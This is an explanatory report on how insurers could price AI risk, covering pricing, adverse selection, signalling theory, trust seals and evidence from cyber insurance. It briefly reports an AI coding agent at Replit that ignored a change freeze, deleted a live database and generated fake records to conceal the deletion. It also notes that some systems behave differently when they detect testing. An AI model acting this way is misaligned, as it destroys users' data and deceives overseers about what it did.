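# Signals for underwriting AI risk: company governance, system performance, robustness and guardrails

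## Why do insurers need indirect signals of AI risk?

Insurance shifts the cost of an uncertain loss from a person or company to an insurer in return for a fixed payment, the premium. The insurer first underwrites the applicant, which means deciding whether to offer cover, on what terms and at what price. For fires, car crashes and injuries at work, underwriters rely on long records of past claims. Businesses now also want to insure against losses from artificial intelligence, for instance when a chatbot misinforms a customer or when an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with little supervision) destroys a company's data. Hardly any claims records exist for these losses, so underwriters have to use proxy signals, which are attributes of the applicant that they can observe now and that may help them estimate future losses.

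### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer bases its price mainly on the expected loss, which is the number of claims it expects in a period multiplied by their average cost. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bakeries against fire, and its records show that one in 200 has a fire each year, at an average cost of $80,000. It should expect 50 claims a year and $4 million in payments, or $400 per bakery. It will charge more than that because it also has to pay staff and brokers, hold capital against bad years and make a profit. At a premium of $600, its loss ratio (claims costs as a share of premiums) would be about 67%.

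The two factors in that multiplication are claim frequency (how often losses happen) and severity (what each one costs). Frequency depends on exposure, the amount of activity that can cause a loss. A count of buildings may be enough for bakeries, but a motor insurer would rather know the miles driven. The closest equivalent for an AI system is probably the volume of work it handles.

An insurer that covers many bakeries can predict roughly how many will burn each year without knowing which ones. If it covers 10,000 bakeries and expects 50 claims a year, the actual number will typically differ from 50 by about seven, or 14%, provided the fires are independent. With only 100 bakeries, it expects half a claim a year, and the typical deviation is larger than the expected number. Pooling depends on losses being bounded in size and roughly independent. A fault in one widely used AI model could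 break that independence by hitting thousands of customers at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

The frequency and severity in the bakery calculation both came from past claims, and it takes a fair number of claims to estimate them accurately. The typical relative error in a frequency estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of claims used, which is 10% after 100 claims and 50% after four. Estimating severity also requires a record of how large past claims were.

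Good records also let an insurer tell risky applicants from safe ones. An insurer that can't do this faces two problems that economists including George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed in the 1970s.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier applicants to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose two companies run voice agents that give customers financial advice. One filters the agent's answers, has staff review the doubtful ones, and expects to lose $20,000 a year. The other does neither and expects to lose $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the average, $60,000. The careful company knows its expected loss is a third of that price, so it declines. The insurer then covers only the careless company, collecting $60,000 a year and expecting to pay out $100,000.

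Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once a loss is insured. For example, a retailer might require a person to approve every refund above $200 that its AI agent proposes. After buying cover, it might drop that step because reviewers cost money and the insurer now pays for the mistakes.

Insurers are badly placed to detect either problem. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The survey found that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and often do not know whether a customer uses AI.

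### Who suffers the loss, and what it looks like

Applicants for AI cover occupy different positions in a supply chain. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supply the general-purpose models. Other companies build products on those models. Cursor makes a coding tool, ElevenLabs makes voice agents, and Harvey makes software for lawyers. Deployers, such as a bank, a hospital group or an airline, use an AI system in their own operations or offer it to customers. A company can hold more than one of these positions.

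Contracts shift much of the risk to the deployer. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that spends $50,000 a year on the model and causes $2 million of harm with it could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. The large providers protect customers against intellectual-property claims, but not against claims for bodily injury, discrimination or defamation.

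An insurer might have to cover liability losses, in which a company must compensate a third party for harm and also pay legal costs. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy. A Canadian tribunal later held the airline to it and ordered it to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

Replit's customers build software by instructing an AI coding agent. After a user told the agent to freeze all changes, it deleted a live database and generated about 4,000 fake records that concealed the deletion. For the database's owner, this is a first-party loss, consisting of the cost of restoring the data and any business lost in the meantime. If the owner sued Replit, it would also be a liability loss for Replit, and two insurers could receive claims for the same event.

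In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements that Google's AI search feature had generated about it. The company says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of these statements. CSIS reports that the company is seeking $110 million for defamation, but this figure does not indicate what a court would award.

### Why past claims are a weak guide

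Insurers have few recorded losses from AI. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Most specialist AI insurers are too new to have a claims record. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 14 products that offer AI cover and found no published claims history for any of them. Two of the sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been writing such policies for less than two years. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but does not publish its losses on those policies.

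Lawsuits fill part of the gap. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer suits over AI against US businesses in 2025, up 140% on the year before. A suit is a poor substitute for a paid claim, though. Many settle privately, often long after the event. Other failures never come to light, because an agent that has gone wrong may keep producing plausible output. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, make both points in a long blueprint for an AI insurance market. (Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI cover, so the blueprint's case for more of it comes from an interested party. Its other contributors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers.)

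The amounts on record also vary too much for an underwriter to get a usable average. The Air Canada refund and the $110 million claim against Google over its search feature both concern a system that confidently generates false content, yet they differ by a factor of more than 100,000. CSIS attributes a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic to the same failure mode, but neither fits that description. People committed the Arup fraud with a deepfake, and the Anthropic settlement was about copyright.

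A longer claims record would be of limited help, because the technology changes faster than claims arrive. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task a coding agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a twelve-month policy, and claims from two years ago involve systems that could finish only tasks one sixty-fourth as long.

AIUC's own analysis, which the blueprint includes, suggests that old figures can mislead insurers about both the frequency and the severity of AI incidents. It compares an index of publicly recorded incidents with an index of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. An insurer that had priced its 2025 business on the 2023 rate would have overestimated frequency about fivefold.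 Over the same years, the worst cases went from refund disputes to wrongful-death suits, so old figures would have understated severity. Nobody knows which error is larger. Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, so they probably show only the direction of the two trends.

Risk also differs between systems built on the same model. One model can run both a coding assistant that might delete a start-up's software and a phone agent that might give a pensioner ruinous advice. Even two phone agents with the same model and job can differ greatly in risk if only one has a filter on its answers and a person it can turn to for help. Trout and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were of similar age and ability, but the results varied dramatically,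 apparently because their safeguards differed. That experiment compared different models, so it is only indirect evidence about two products built on one model. But a deployer who adds an approval step changes the risk without changing the model, and a claims average for "companies that use model X" would not reflect that difference.

Old claims still have some value. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, told analysts that much AI risk is an "evolution of an existing risk or peril", and that he was not certain any of it was wholly new to insurance. Trout and colleagues likewise suggest using decades of claims on product liability, professional negligence and intellectual property as a baseline. This should work better for severity than for frequency, because the amount a court awards for a death or bad advice depends mostly on the harm. Old claims are little help in estimating how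 often a particular AI system will cause that harm, since that depends on the system.

### Where the market stands in late 2026

Most insurance cover for AI losses is unintended. Ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay when AI causes a kind of loss the policy already covers. Insurers call this silent coverage. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says a crash by an autonomous vehicle may fall under general liability insurance, and discrimination by an AI hiring tool under employment practices liability insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in silent coverage in March 2026. Insurers had not priced this exposure, and neither they nor their policyholders could be sure which claims would succeed.

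Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI from the policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, made three optional exclusions for general liability policies available from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the separate cover for products and finished work. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), which is the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses".

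The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusion broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a builder who uses AI only for one cost estimate on a job. A later claim on that job could fall within the exclusion. Some insurers have written even broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley filed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's assertion that AI was used might alone be enough to void the cover.

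Filings for the exclusions grew quickly. Rosanes reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level filing records of generative-AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. According to a press report cited by CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. But a filing only gives an insurer the right to use a clause, so it is weak evidence of how many policies contain it. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when Jergler (2026) asked him in July for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

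A few insurers sell affirmative coverage, meaning policies that expressly cover AI losses. Munich Re's policy pays when a model's measured accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target. Armilla covers hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. For small contractors, Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from state-regulated insurers that restores the coverage the exclusions remove.

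Leung and colleagues provide the most detailed map of this coverage. They compared 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain, with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without any public position, and settled disagreements by discussion, leaning towards the more cautious code. About two-thirds had no public position. Of the other 461, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded.

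Those shares are based on what insurers say in public. If a product page named "hallucination", the coders marked it as covered without seeing the contract, so Leung and colleagues call their affirmative figure an upper bound. The shares also depend on which items were coded. More than half of the 26 are affirmative products, each counts the same however few policies it has sold, and two of them supply over a third of the affirmative codes. The 27.5% silent figure can therefore be compatible with Trout's 90%, because the first is a share of the combinations in a table and the second is an estimate of where the exposure lies. In a matrix of 14 AI risks and the eight main kinds of corporate insurance from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded.

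Leung and colleagues also cite a companion paper that compares the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data, had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes. Public incident lists surely miss less visible failures like drift, so the mismatch may be smaller than it appears, but the comparison gives little reason to think that loss experience has shaped what insurers offer.

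Before any claim arrives, an underwriter can inspect the applicant's governance, meaning the responsibilities, rules and records by which the company controls its AI. Certificates and audits add an outsider's judgement of that governance. The underwriter can also examine how the system is deployed, including what it does, for whom, how often and with what permissions. Tests can measure the system's performance, meaning how often it fails under expected conditions, and its robustness to changes in inputs, tools or surroundings. Finally, the underwriter can inspect the guardrails, which are the filters, permission limits and human approvals that prevent or limit harmful behaviour.

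## When is an attribute a credible signal of insurable risk?

An underwriter could collect hundreds of facts about an applicant's use of AI, but many would have little to do with the applicant's future losses. If a retailer has a person approve every refund above $200 that its AI agent proposes, that approval step should pass five tests before an insurer charges the retailer less for it.

- It predicts loss. Retailers with an approval step should lose less, on average, than retailers without one.
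- It adds to what the insurer already knows. If mostly small retailers use approval steps, and the insurer already charges small retailers less, the step may add nothing.
- The insurer can verify it. A written policy proves only that someone wrote it, so logs of who approved each refund are better evidence. Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. They suggest lower premiums for applicants who give testers deeper access.
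- It costs a careless company more to show than a careful one. A careful retailer already pays staff to review refunds, so showing the logs costs it almost nothing. A careless one would have to hire reviewers or forge the logs.
- It stays true through the policy period. Moral hazard could lead the retailer to drop the step, or it could let the agent do new things that nobody reviews.

*ASOP No. 12* (2005), the Actuarial Standards Board's standard on sorting customers into risk classes, gives US actuaries a similar list of considerations. It includes a characteristic's relationship to expected outcomes, its causality, its objectivity and its practicality, but has no separate criterion for how hard the characteristic is to fake. That omission matters little for a trait like age, but it matters more for an AI policy, which a company can rewrite quickly.

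### How much a signal improves the price

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that look identical on paper. The 800 careful ones have expected losses of $10,000 a year each, and the 200 careless ones $60,000. Expected losses total $20 million a year, so a flat price, leaving out expenses and profit, is $20,000 per company. That is $10,000 too much for each careful company and $40,000 too little for each careless one.

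The insurer then introduces a check that 90% of the careful companies pass, but only 30% of the careless ones.

| Result | Careful companies | Careless companies | Total expected loss | Fair price per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 720 | 60 | $10.8 million | about $13,800 |
| Fail | 80 | 140 | $9.2 million | about $41,800 |

Most careful companies now pay about $6,200 less. But the check misclassifies some companies, so 80 careful ones pay more than twice the old price and 60 careless ones pay less than a quarter of their expected losses.

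Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, give a formula for how much information of this kind is worth. Let Y be a company's loss during the policy, X the facts that the insurer already knows, and Z the new signal. With X alone, the most accurate price is E[Y | X], the average loss among companies that share those facts. Accuracy here means the smallest average squared error, so a miss of $40,000 counts 16 times as much as a miss of $10,000. Adding Z reduces the average squared error by

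E[Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X)]

To calculate this, the insurer groups companies that look alike on X. Within each group, it works out a fair price for each value of Z and calculates the variance of those prices around the group's average. It then averages these variances over all the groups. The formula works because losses within a group vary for two reasons. Companies with different values of Z have different average losses, and companies with the same Z still differ because of luck and unmeasured factors. Knowing Z removes only the variation between the averages.

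In the example, X is the same for every company. The fair prices are about $13,800 for 78% of companies and $41,800 for 22%, and their variance is about 134 million squared dollars. A perfect check, which identified every careless company, would give a variance of 400 million. The check in the example therefore achieves about a third of the possible improvement, and it reduces the typical gap between a company's price and its own expected loss from $20,000 to about $16,300.

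The value of a check depends on what the insurer already knows. If the insurer could already identify careful companies from other records, the check would add no useful information, even though companies that passed would still lose less than those that failed.

The formula also assumes that the insurer knows the true average loss for each group, but in practice it has to estimate them. Xu and colleagues show that estimation error reduces the gain. The error grows with the number of features the insurer uses and shrinks as comparable records accumulate. An insurer with only a few AI claims could make its prices worse by adding an informative signal, so it probably has to choose a few signals and rely on outside evidence that they predict losses.

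### What happens when careless companies learn to pass

The difference between the two prices is about $28,000 a year, so a careless company has reason to spend up to that much on passing. If the careless companies hire consultants who coach them through the check without changing how their AI systems run, and their pass rate rises to 90%, then 720 careful and 180 careless companies pass, with an average expected loss of $20,000. The 100 companies that fail have the same average, so the fair price is the same for both groups and the insurer learns nothing from a pass.

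If an insurer failed to notice and kept its old prices, and every company still bought cover, it would collect about $16.6 million against expected losses of $20 million. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people gain from scoring well on it.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives a condition under which a signal can stay credible despite this pressure. It studies employers who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, and it calls attributes that applicants can change "signals" and those they cannot change "indices". For an AI insurer, a company's written policy is a signal and its record of past incidents is an index. A loan applicant could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the cost would far exceed the gain, so lenders can treat home ownership as almost an index. An AI insurer can treat a company's industry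 the same way, because a hospital would not move into another business to get cheaper cover.

In Spence's main example, workers produce either 1 or 2 units of value. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 available without it. Only the more productive workers get educated, so employers pay each worker what that worker produces. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

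In the insurance example, the check is a credible signal only if passing it costs a careless company more than the $28,000 it saves, and a careful company less. A written AI policy fails this condition because any company can copy one. A year of logs from a system that rarely makes mistakes is more likely to meet it. The careful company already has these logs, while the careless one must either forge them or fix its system, which would make it a careful company.

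A difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less productive workers, and three would cost the productive workers too much. An insurer could have the same problem if the only checks available were a cheap questionnaire and an audit too expensive for most careful companies.

Employers can also keep an education requirement that doesn't help them tell more productive workers from less productive ones. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Even the less productive workers gain by getting the 0.4 units, so everyone gets them. The average worker then produces 1.5, as employers expected, so employers have no reason to drop the requirement, even though it costs every worker money.

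Employers in Spence's model learn how productive their recruits are and change their offers if they were wrong. AI insurers get this feedback slowly because they see few claims. If an insurer rejects every company without a particular control, it never learns how many claims those companies would have made, so it can't test whether the control predicts fewer claims.

### Letting applicants sort themselves

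An insurer without a signal it trusts can still learn something about applicants' risk from the policies they choose. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a market in which customers know their own chance of an accident and insurers do not. Insurers offer policies that each have a fixed price and amount of cover, and safe and risky customers choose different ones.

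Suppose each company in the earlier example faces one possible loss of $1 million, with a 1% chance for a careful company and 6% for a careless one. One policy costs $60,000 and pays the full loss. The other costs $2,000 and pays only $200,000.

The small policy costs a careful company $10,000 a year on average, including the loss it would bear itself, so it has little reason to pay $60,000 for full cover. A careless company would pay $50,000 on average with the small policy, which is still less than full cover. But it would also face a 6% chance of an $800,000 bill, and a moderately cautious company would pay the extra $10,000 to avoid that. Each company's choice therefore shows whether it is careful or careless, and the insurer breaks even on both policies.

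Under this arrangement, careful companies go without most of the cover they want. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that this loss does not benefit the risky customers. A careful company with a credible signal could instead buy full cover for $10,000, so careful companies have an interest in good tests and audits.

A single policy for everyone would not last in this model, because a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price. This would attract only the safe customers and leave the first insurer with the risky ones. When risky customers are rare, the two-policy menu can also fail, leaving the market with no stable outcome, because a rival could profitably offer a single policy that both groups prefer.

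Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) object that Spence's model and Rothschild and Stiglitz's model both let customers differ in only one respect. They also object that Spence's model has too many possible outcomes, while Rothschild and Stiglitz's often has no stable outcome. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko found that a stable outcome always exists once insurers and customers can decide what information to disclose.

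For underwriting AI, the most important objection is that companies differ in wealth and caution as well as in risk. A rich, careless company might willingly accept an $800,000 bill. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring frontier AI, discusses advantageous selection, the opposite of adverse selection. The customers who worry most may both buy more insurance and take more care, in which case a request for full cover would suggest lower risk. Without claims data, an underwriter cannot tell which pattern dominates among AI companies, so the amount of cover an applicant wants is weak evidence about its risk.

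### A certificate that went to the wrong websites

In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites. It assessed their behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

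Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise confidence only if trustworthy applicants hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. The check in the 1,000-company example meets this condition, with pass rates of 90% and 30%. TRUSTe's seal does not, because about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had one, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites.

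Certified sites tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail. When Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, the link between the seal and bad behavior weakened but remained statistically significant. The tests also covered conduct outside TRUSTe's rules, which mostly concerned privacy policies. A site could follow those rules and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman responds that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An insurer could make the same mistake by relying on an AI certificate that covers data security when the policy covers bad advice.

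TRUSTe had weak incentives to be strict, because the sites it certified paid its fees. It relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may have improved the sites, but a 12% rejection rate makes a seal informative only if the rejected sites are worse than the accepted ones, and TRUSTe gave no evidence of that in its reply.

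The seal could also become outdated. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, approved a final order against TRUSTe after alleging that it had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing.

The seal seems to have become a less reliable sign of trustworthiness as it became better known. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which made it worth buying for dubious sites. The trend is less certain than the main comparison, because Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that their behaviour had not changed.

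BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local bureau and examined them in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though with so few failures the difference from other sites could be chance. This careful verification was slow, and few sites chose to go through it. The program had issued only 631 certificates and built up a backlog, and it later closed to new applicants.

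### Does the attribute reduce losses or only accompany lower ones?

An insurer can use an attribute to set prices without knowing why it predicts losses. Suppose companies that publish long reports about AI safety make fewer claims, but only because careful companies like to write such reports. A discount for publishing one would be accurate as long as careless companies didn't publish one. Once the insurer demands a report, careless companies will write one too. The reports will no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and losses will be as high as before.

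An approval step for large refunds is different because it can stop a bad refund. If the insurer demands it and every retailer adopts it properly, the insurer can no longer use it, too, to tell careful retailers from careless ones, but there are fewer losses to pay for.

Suppose the careless companies' pass rate rises from 30% to 90%, so that 120 more of the 1,000 companies pass. If those 120 passed through coaching, total expected losses stay at $20 million. If they passed by fixing their systems, so that each of them now expects to lose $10,000, the total falls to $14 million and the fair price for companies that pass is about $13,300. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so an insurer would have to inspect the systems or wait for claims to find out which had happened.

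Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between pricing and prevention in simulations based on records of AI agents' actions. Using the records to set more accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged, since a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. But using them to trigger a review before a risky action cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% on 1,000 real records from coding agents. The researchers set the dollar amounts using their own rules rather than paid claims, so the size of that reduction is uncertain.

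Careful companies tend to have many controls at once, so comparing companies with and without a particular control can't easily show that the control reduces losses. With AI, a tester can run the same agent on the same tasks with the control on and then off, which is rarely possible elsewhere in insurance. The tasks still need to be realistic, and some systems behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

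Contract terms can help deter faking. If cover depends on keeping the approval step in place, a retailer that lies about it risks having the insurer refuse its claims. A careless company stands to lose more from this because it expects more claims, and this gives the difference in cost that Spence's model requires. But to refuse a claim on these grounds, the insurer must be able to establish after a loss whether anyone was really approving the refunds, so it needs reliable logs.

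## How well have such signals predicted losses in other kinds of insurance?

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, stolen data and computer failures, is the closest precedent for AI cover. Its underwriters also started with few claims and a technology that kept changing. They asked applicants about their security controls, and later scanned applicants' systems from the internet. There are now enough claims to check how well both kinds of signal predict losses. The largest published checks come from brokers that also sell advice or tools, so these brokers have a reason to find that the signals work.

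### Questionnaire answers and claims

The broker Marsh asks its clients hundreds of questions about their computer security. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a report from its parent group, Marsh McLennan, matches the answers with US claims records from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, the report divides the share of companies answering "no" that had a cyber event by the same share among companies answering "yes". A ratio of 2 means companies without the security control were twice as likely to have an event. An event could be a paid claim or a reported incident that caused no insured loss.

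| Control | Event rate without it, divided by rate with it | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on individual devices | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
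| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

The ratio for hardening depends on the 4% of companies that answered "no". If 1,000 companies took part and 3% of those with hardening had an event, then at that ratio the 40 companies without it would have had about seven events. An estimate based on seven events has a typical error of almost 40%. If the ratio is right, though, those 4% of companies had about 19% of all the events, and an insurer would gain a lot by finding them.

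Marsh McLennan tested each control in isolation, so each ratio may include the benefit of other controls that the same companies had. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give at most about 25% off for excellent security as a whole. Taken at face value, a ratio of 2.23 would justify 55% off for good device security alone, if those companies' claims cost the same as other companies' claims.

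The results for multi-factor authentication (MFA) are odd. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone, and most cyber insurers now insist on it. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more events than companies that didn't (a ratio of 0.85), as did those that required it for their most sensitive data (0.84). Of the three uses, only MFA for remote logins was associated with fewer events, with a ratio above one (1.25). Companies that said they required MFA in all three cases did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

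Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works only when a company uses it everywhere. That is plausible, because an attacker needs just one unprotected way in. But large companies may also be more likely both to use MFA and to be attacked, and some of the "yes" answers may have been wrong. Comparing one answer at a time can't separate these explanations.

A follow-up, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. This raises a similar question about cause, because rehearsals mainly help after an attacker has got in, as Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood* points out. Rehearsals may help companies contain intrusions before they become material, or companies that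 rehearse may be more careful in general.

### Scans from the outside

The company Bitsight rates organizations' security using data it collects over the internet, such as how quickly they fix known flaws and whether their machines are sending spam. An underwriter can get a rating without asking the applicant anything.

In 2022 Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organizations with its own records of attacks that had led to an insurance claim or notification between 2018 and 2021. Bitsight's overall rating and 13 of its components had statistically significant correlations with incidents, and the speed of fixing flaws had the strongest. Bitsight published the results in Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, which doesn't give effect sizes. In a sample that large, a correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to matter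 for pricing.

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) gives effect sizes. Gallagher Re is a reinsurance broker that sells tools for using scan data. It combined Bitsight's scans of about 62,000 companies in 67 countries with more than 1,000 claims, and trained a machine-learning model to predict which companies would file claims. Bitsight had no access to the claims.

When the model used only scans, the fifth of companies it ranked worst were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth it ranked best. Adding facts such as revenue, industry and country raised the ratio to 6.93. Gallagher Re estimates that dropping the worst fifth would have cut an insurer's loss ratio by about 16%. If those companies paid a fifth of the premiums, this means they caused about a third of the losses.

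The model was much worse at telling good companies apart. Companies with the best visible security did not claim materially less than companies whose security was merely good. Such scans therefore give an insurer better grounds for refusing the worst applicants or charging them more than for varying discounts among the rest.

Revenue was the strongest predictor of a claim, followed by the number of internet addresses a company maintains. Both describe how much there is to attack, not how careful the company is. The address count added information because it had surprisingly little correlation with revenue. An insurer might therefore charge a company with high revenue and few addresses less than its revenue alone would suggest.

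Another useful predictor was whether Bitsight's staff had checked by hand which systems belonged to a company. This check is part of how Bitsight prepares its data, though it may reflect some real difference between companies. An insurer that priced on it would be relying on a vendor's practice, which the vendor could change at any time.

The best signals also varied by type of loss and changed over time. For ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, how quickly a company fixed flaws was the strongest security signal. For fraud through hacked or imitated email accounts, settings that verify an email's sender mattered most. Between Gallagher Re's 2022 and 2024 studies, mobile app security became more important and office network security less so, possibly because more people were working from home.

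Insurers adopted scans before they had much of this evidence. In a survey that Gallagher Re presented to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2022), 31 of 33 insurers used scan data and 23 used it to choose customers. The presenters warned that it was uncertain whether the technology could predict claims.

### What questionnaires miss

Trout and colleagues describe questionnaires as slow, rigid and binary, with answers that record a company's state once a year. Gallagher Re's results suggest that annual answers miss useful information. A company's score for fixing flaws predicted claims especially well when the model used the lowest score over twelve months. A company that fell behind on fixes for two months in the summer could truthfully report in December that it was up to date.

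Yes-or-no answers also hide differences of degree. For one question about devices, Marsh McLennan counted a company as having a control only if the control covered at least 75% of its devices, so 74% coverage counted the same as none.

Applicants can also give wrong answers. International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022. Its president signed a statement that the company required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrators, and a $1 million policy began on April 4. In May, ransomware hit ICS, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Another law firm, Browne Jacobson, reports that Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA only for its firewall and not for its servers. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy.

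The two sides settled in late August, before the court could decide whether the answers were false. They agreed to treat the policy as void from its first day, so ICS had no cover for the attack, and each side paid its own legal costs (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Travelers might have struggled at trial. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a law firm's note for business owners, notes that the application's MFA question covered "administrative or privileged access" and did not mention servers. A second form did, but a password plus a security badge for the server room might count as two factors. ICS had also certified its answers only to the best of its signer's knowledge and belief, so under Illinois law Travelers might have had to prove that the signer knew the answers were false.

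ICS could answer "yes" without spending anything, and Travelers checked the answer only after the attack. The risk of losing cover does less to deter false answers when the question is vague enough to argue about. An AI insurer that asks whether "a person reviews the agent's decisions" would have the same problem, because the question does not specify which decisions or what counts as a review.

### Do the best cyber insurers choose better customers?

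If security signals work, insurers that use them well should have lower losses. Trout and colleagues rank the 20 largest US cyber insurers by loss ratio each year. The best quartile averaged a loss ratio of 29% over recent years, more than 20 percentage points below the market. During the surge in ransomware, the gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain differences this large, and that the best insurers also select customers carefully, require controls and help customers prevent losses.

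Loss ratios do differ widely between insurers. In 2024 they ranged from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr among the top 20, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. But Trout and colleagues choose the best-performing quarter of insurers after seeing the results, which guarantees a gap even if every insurer is equally skilled. If luck alone moved the loss ratios of 20 identical insurers by a typical 20 points in a year, the luckiest five would finish about 49 points below the unluckiest five.

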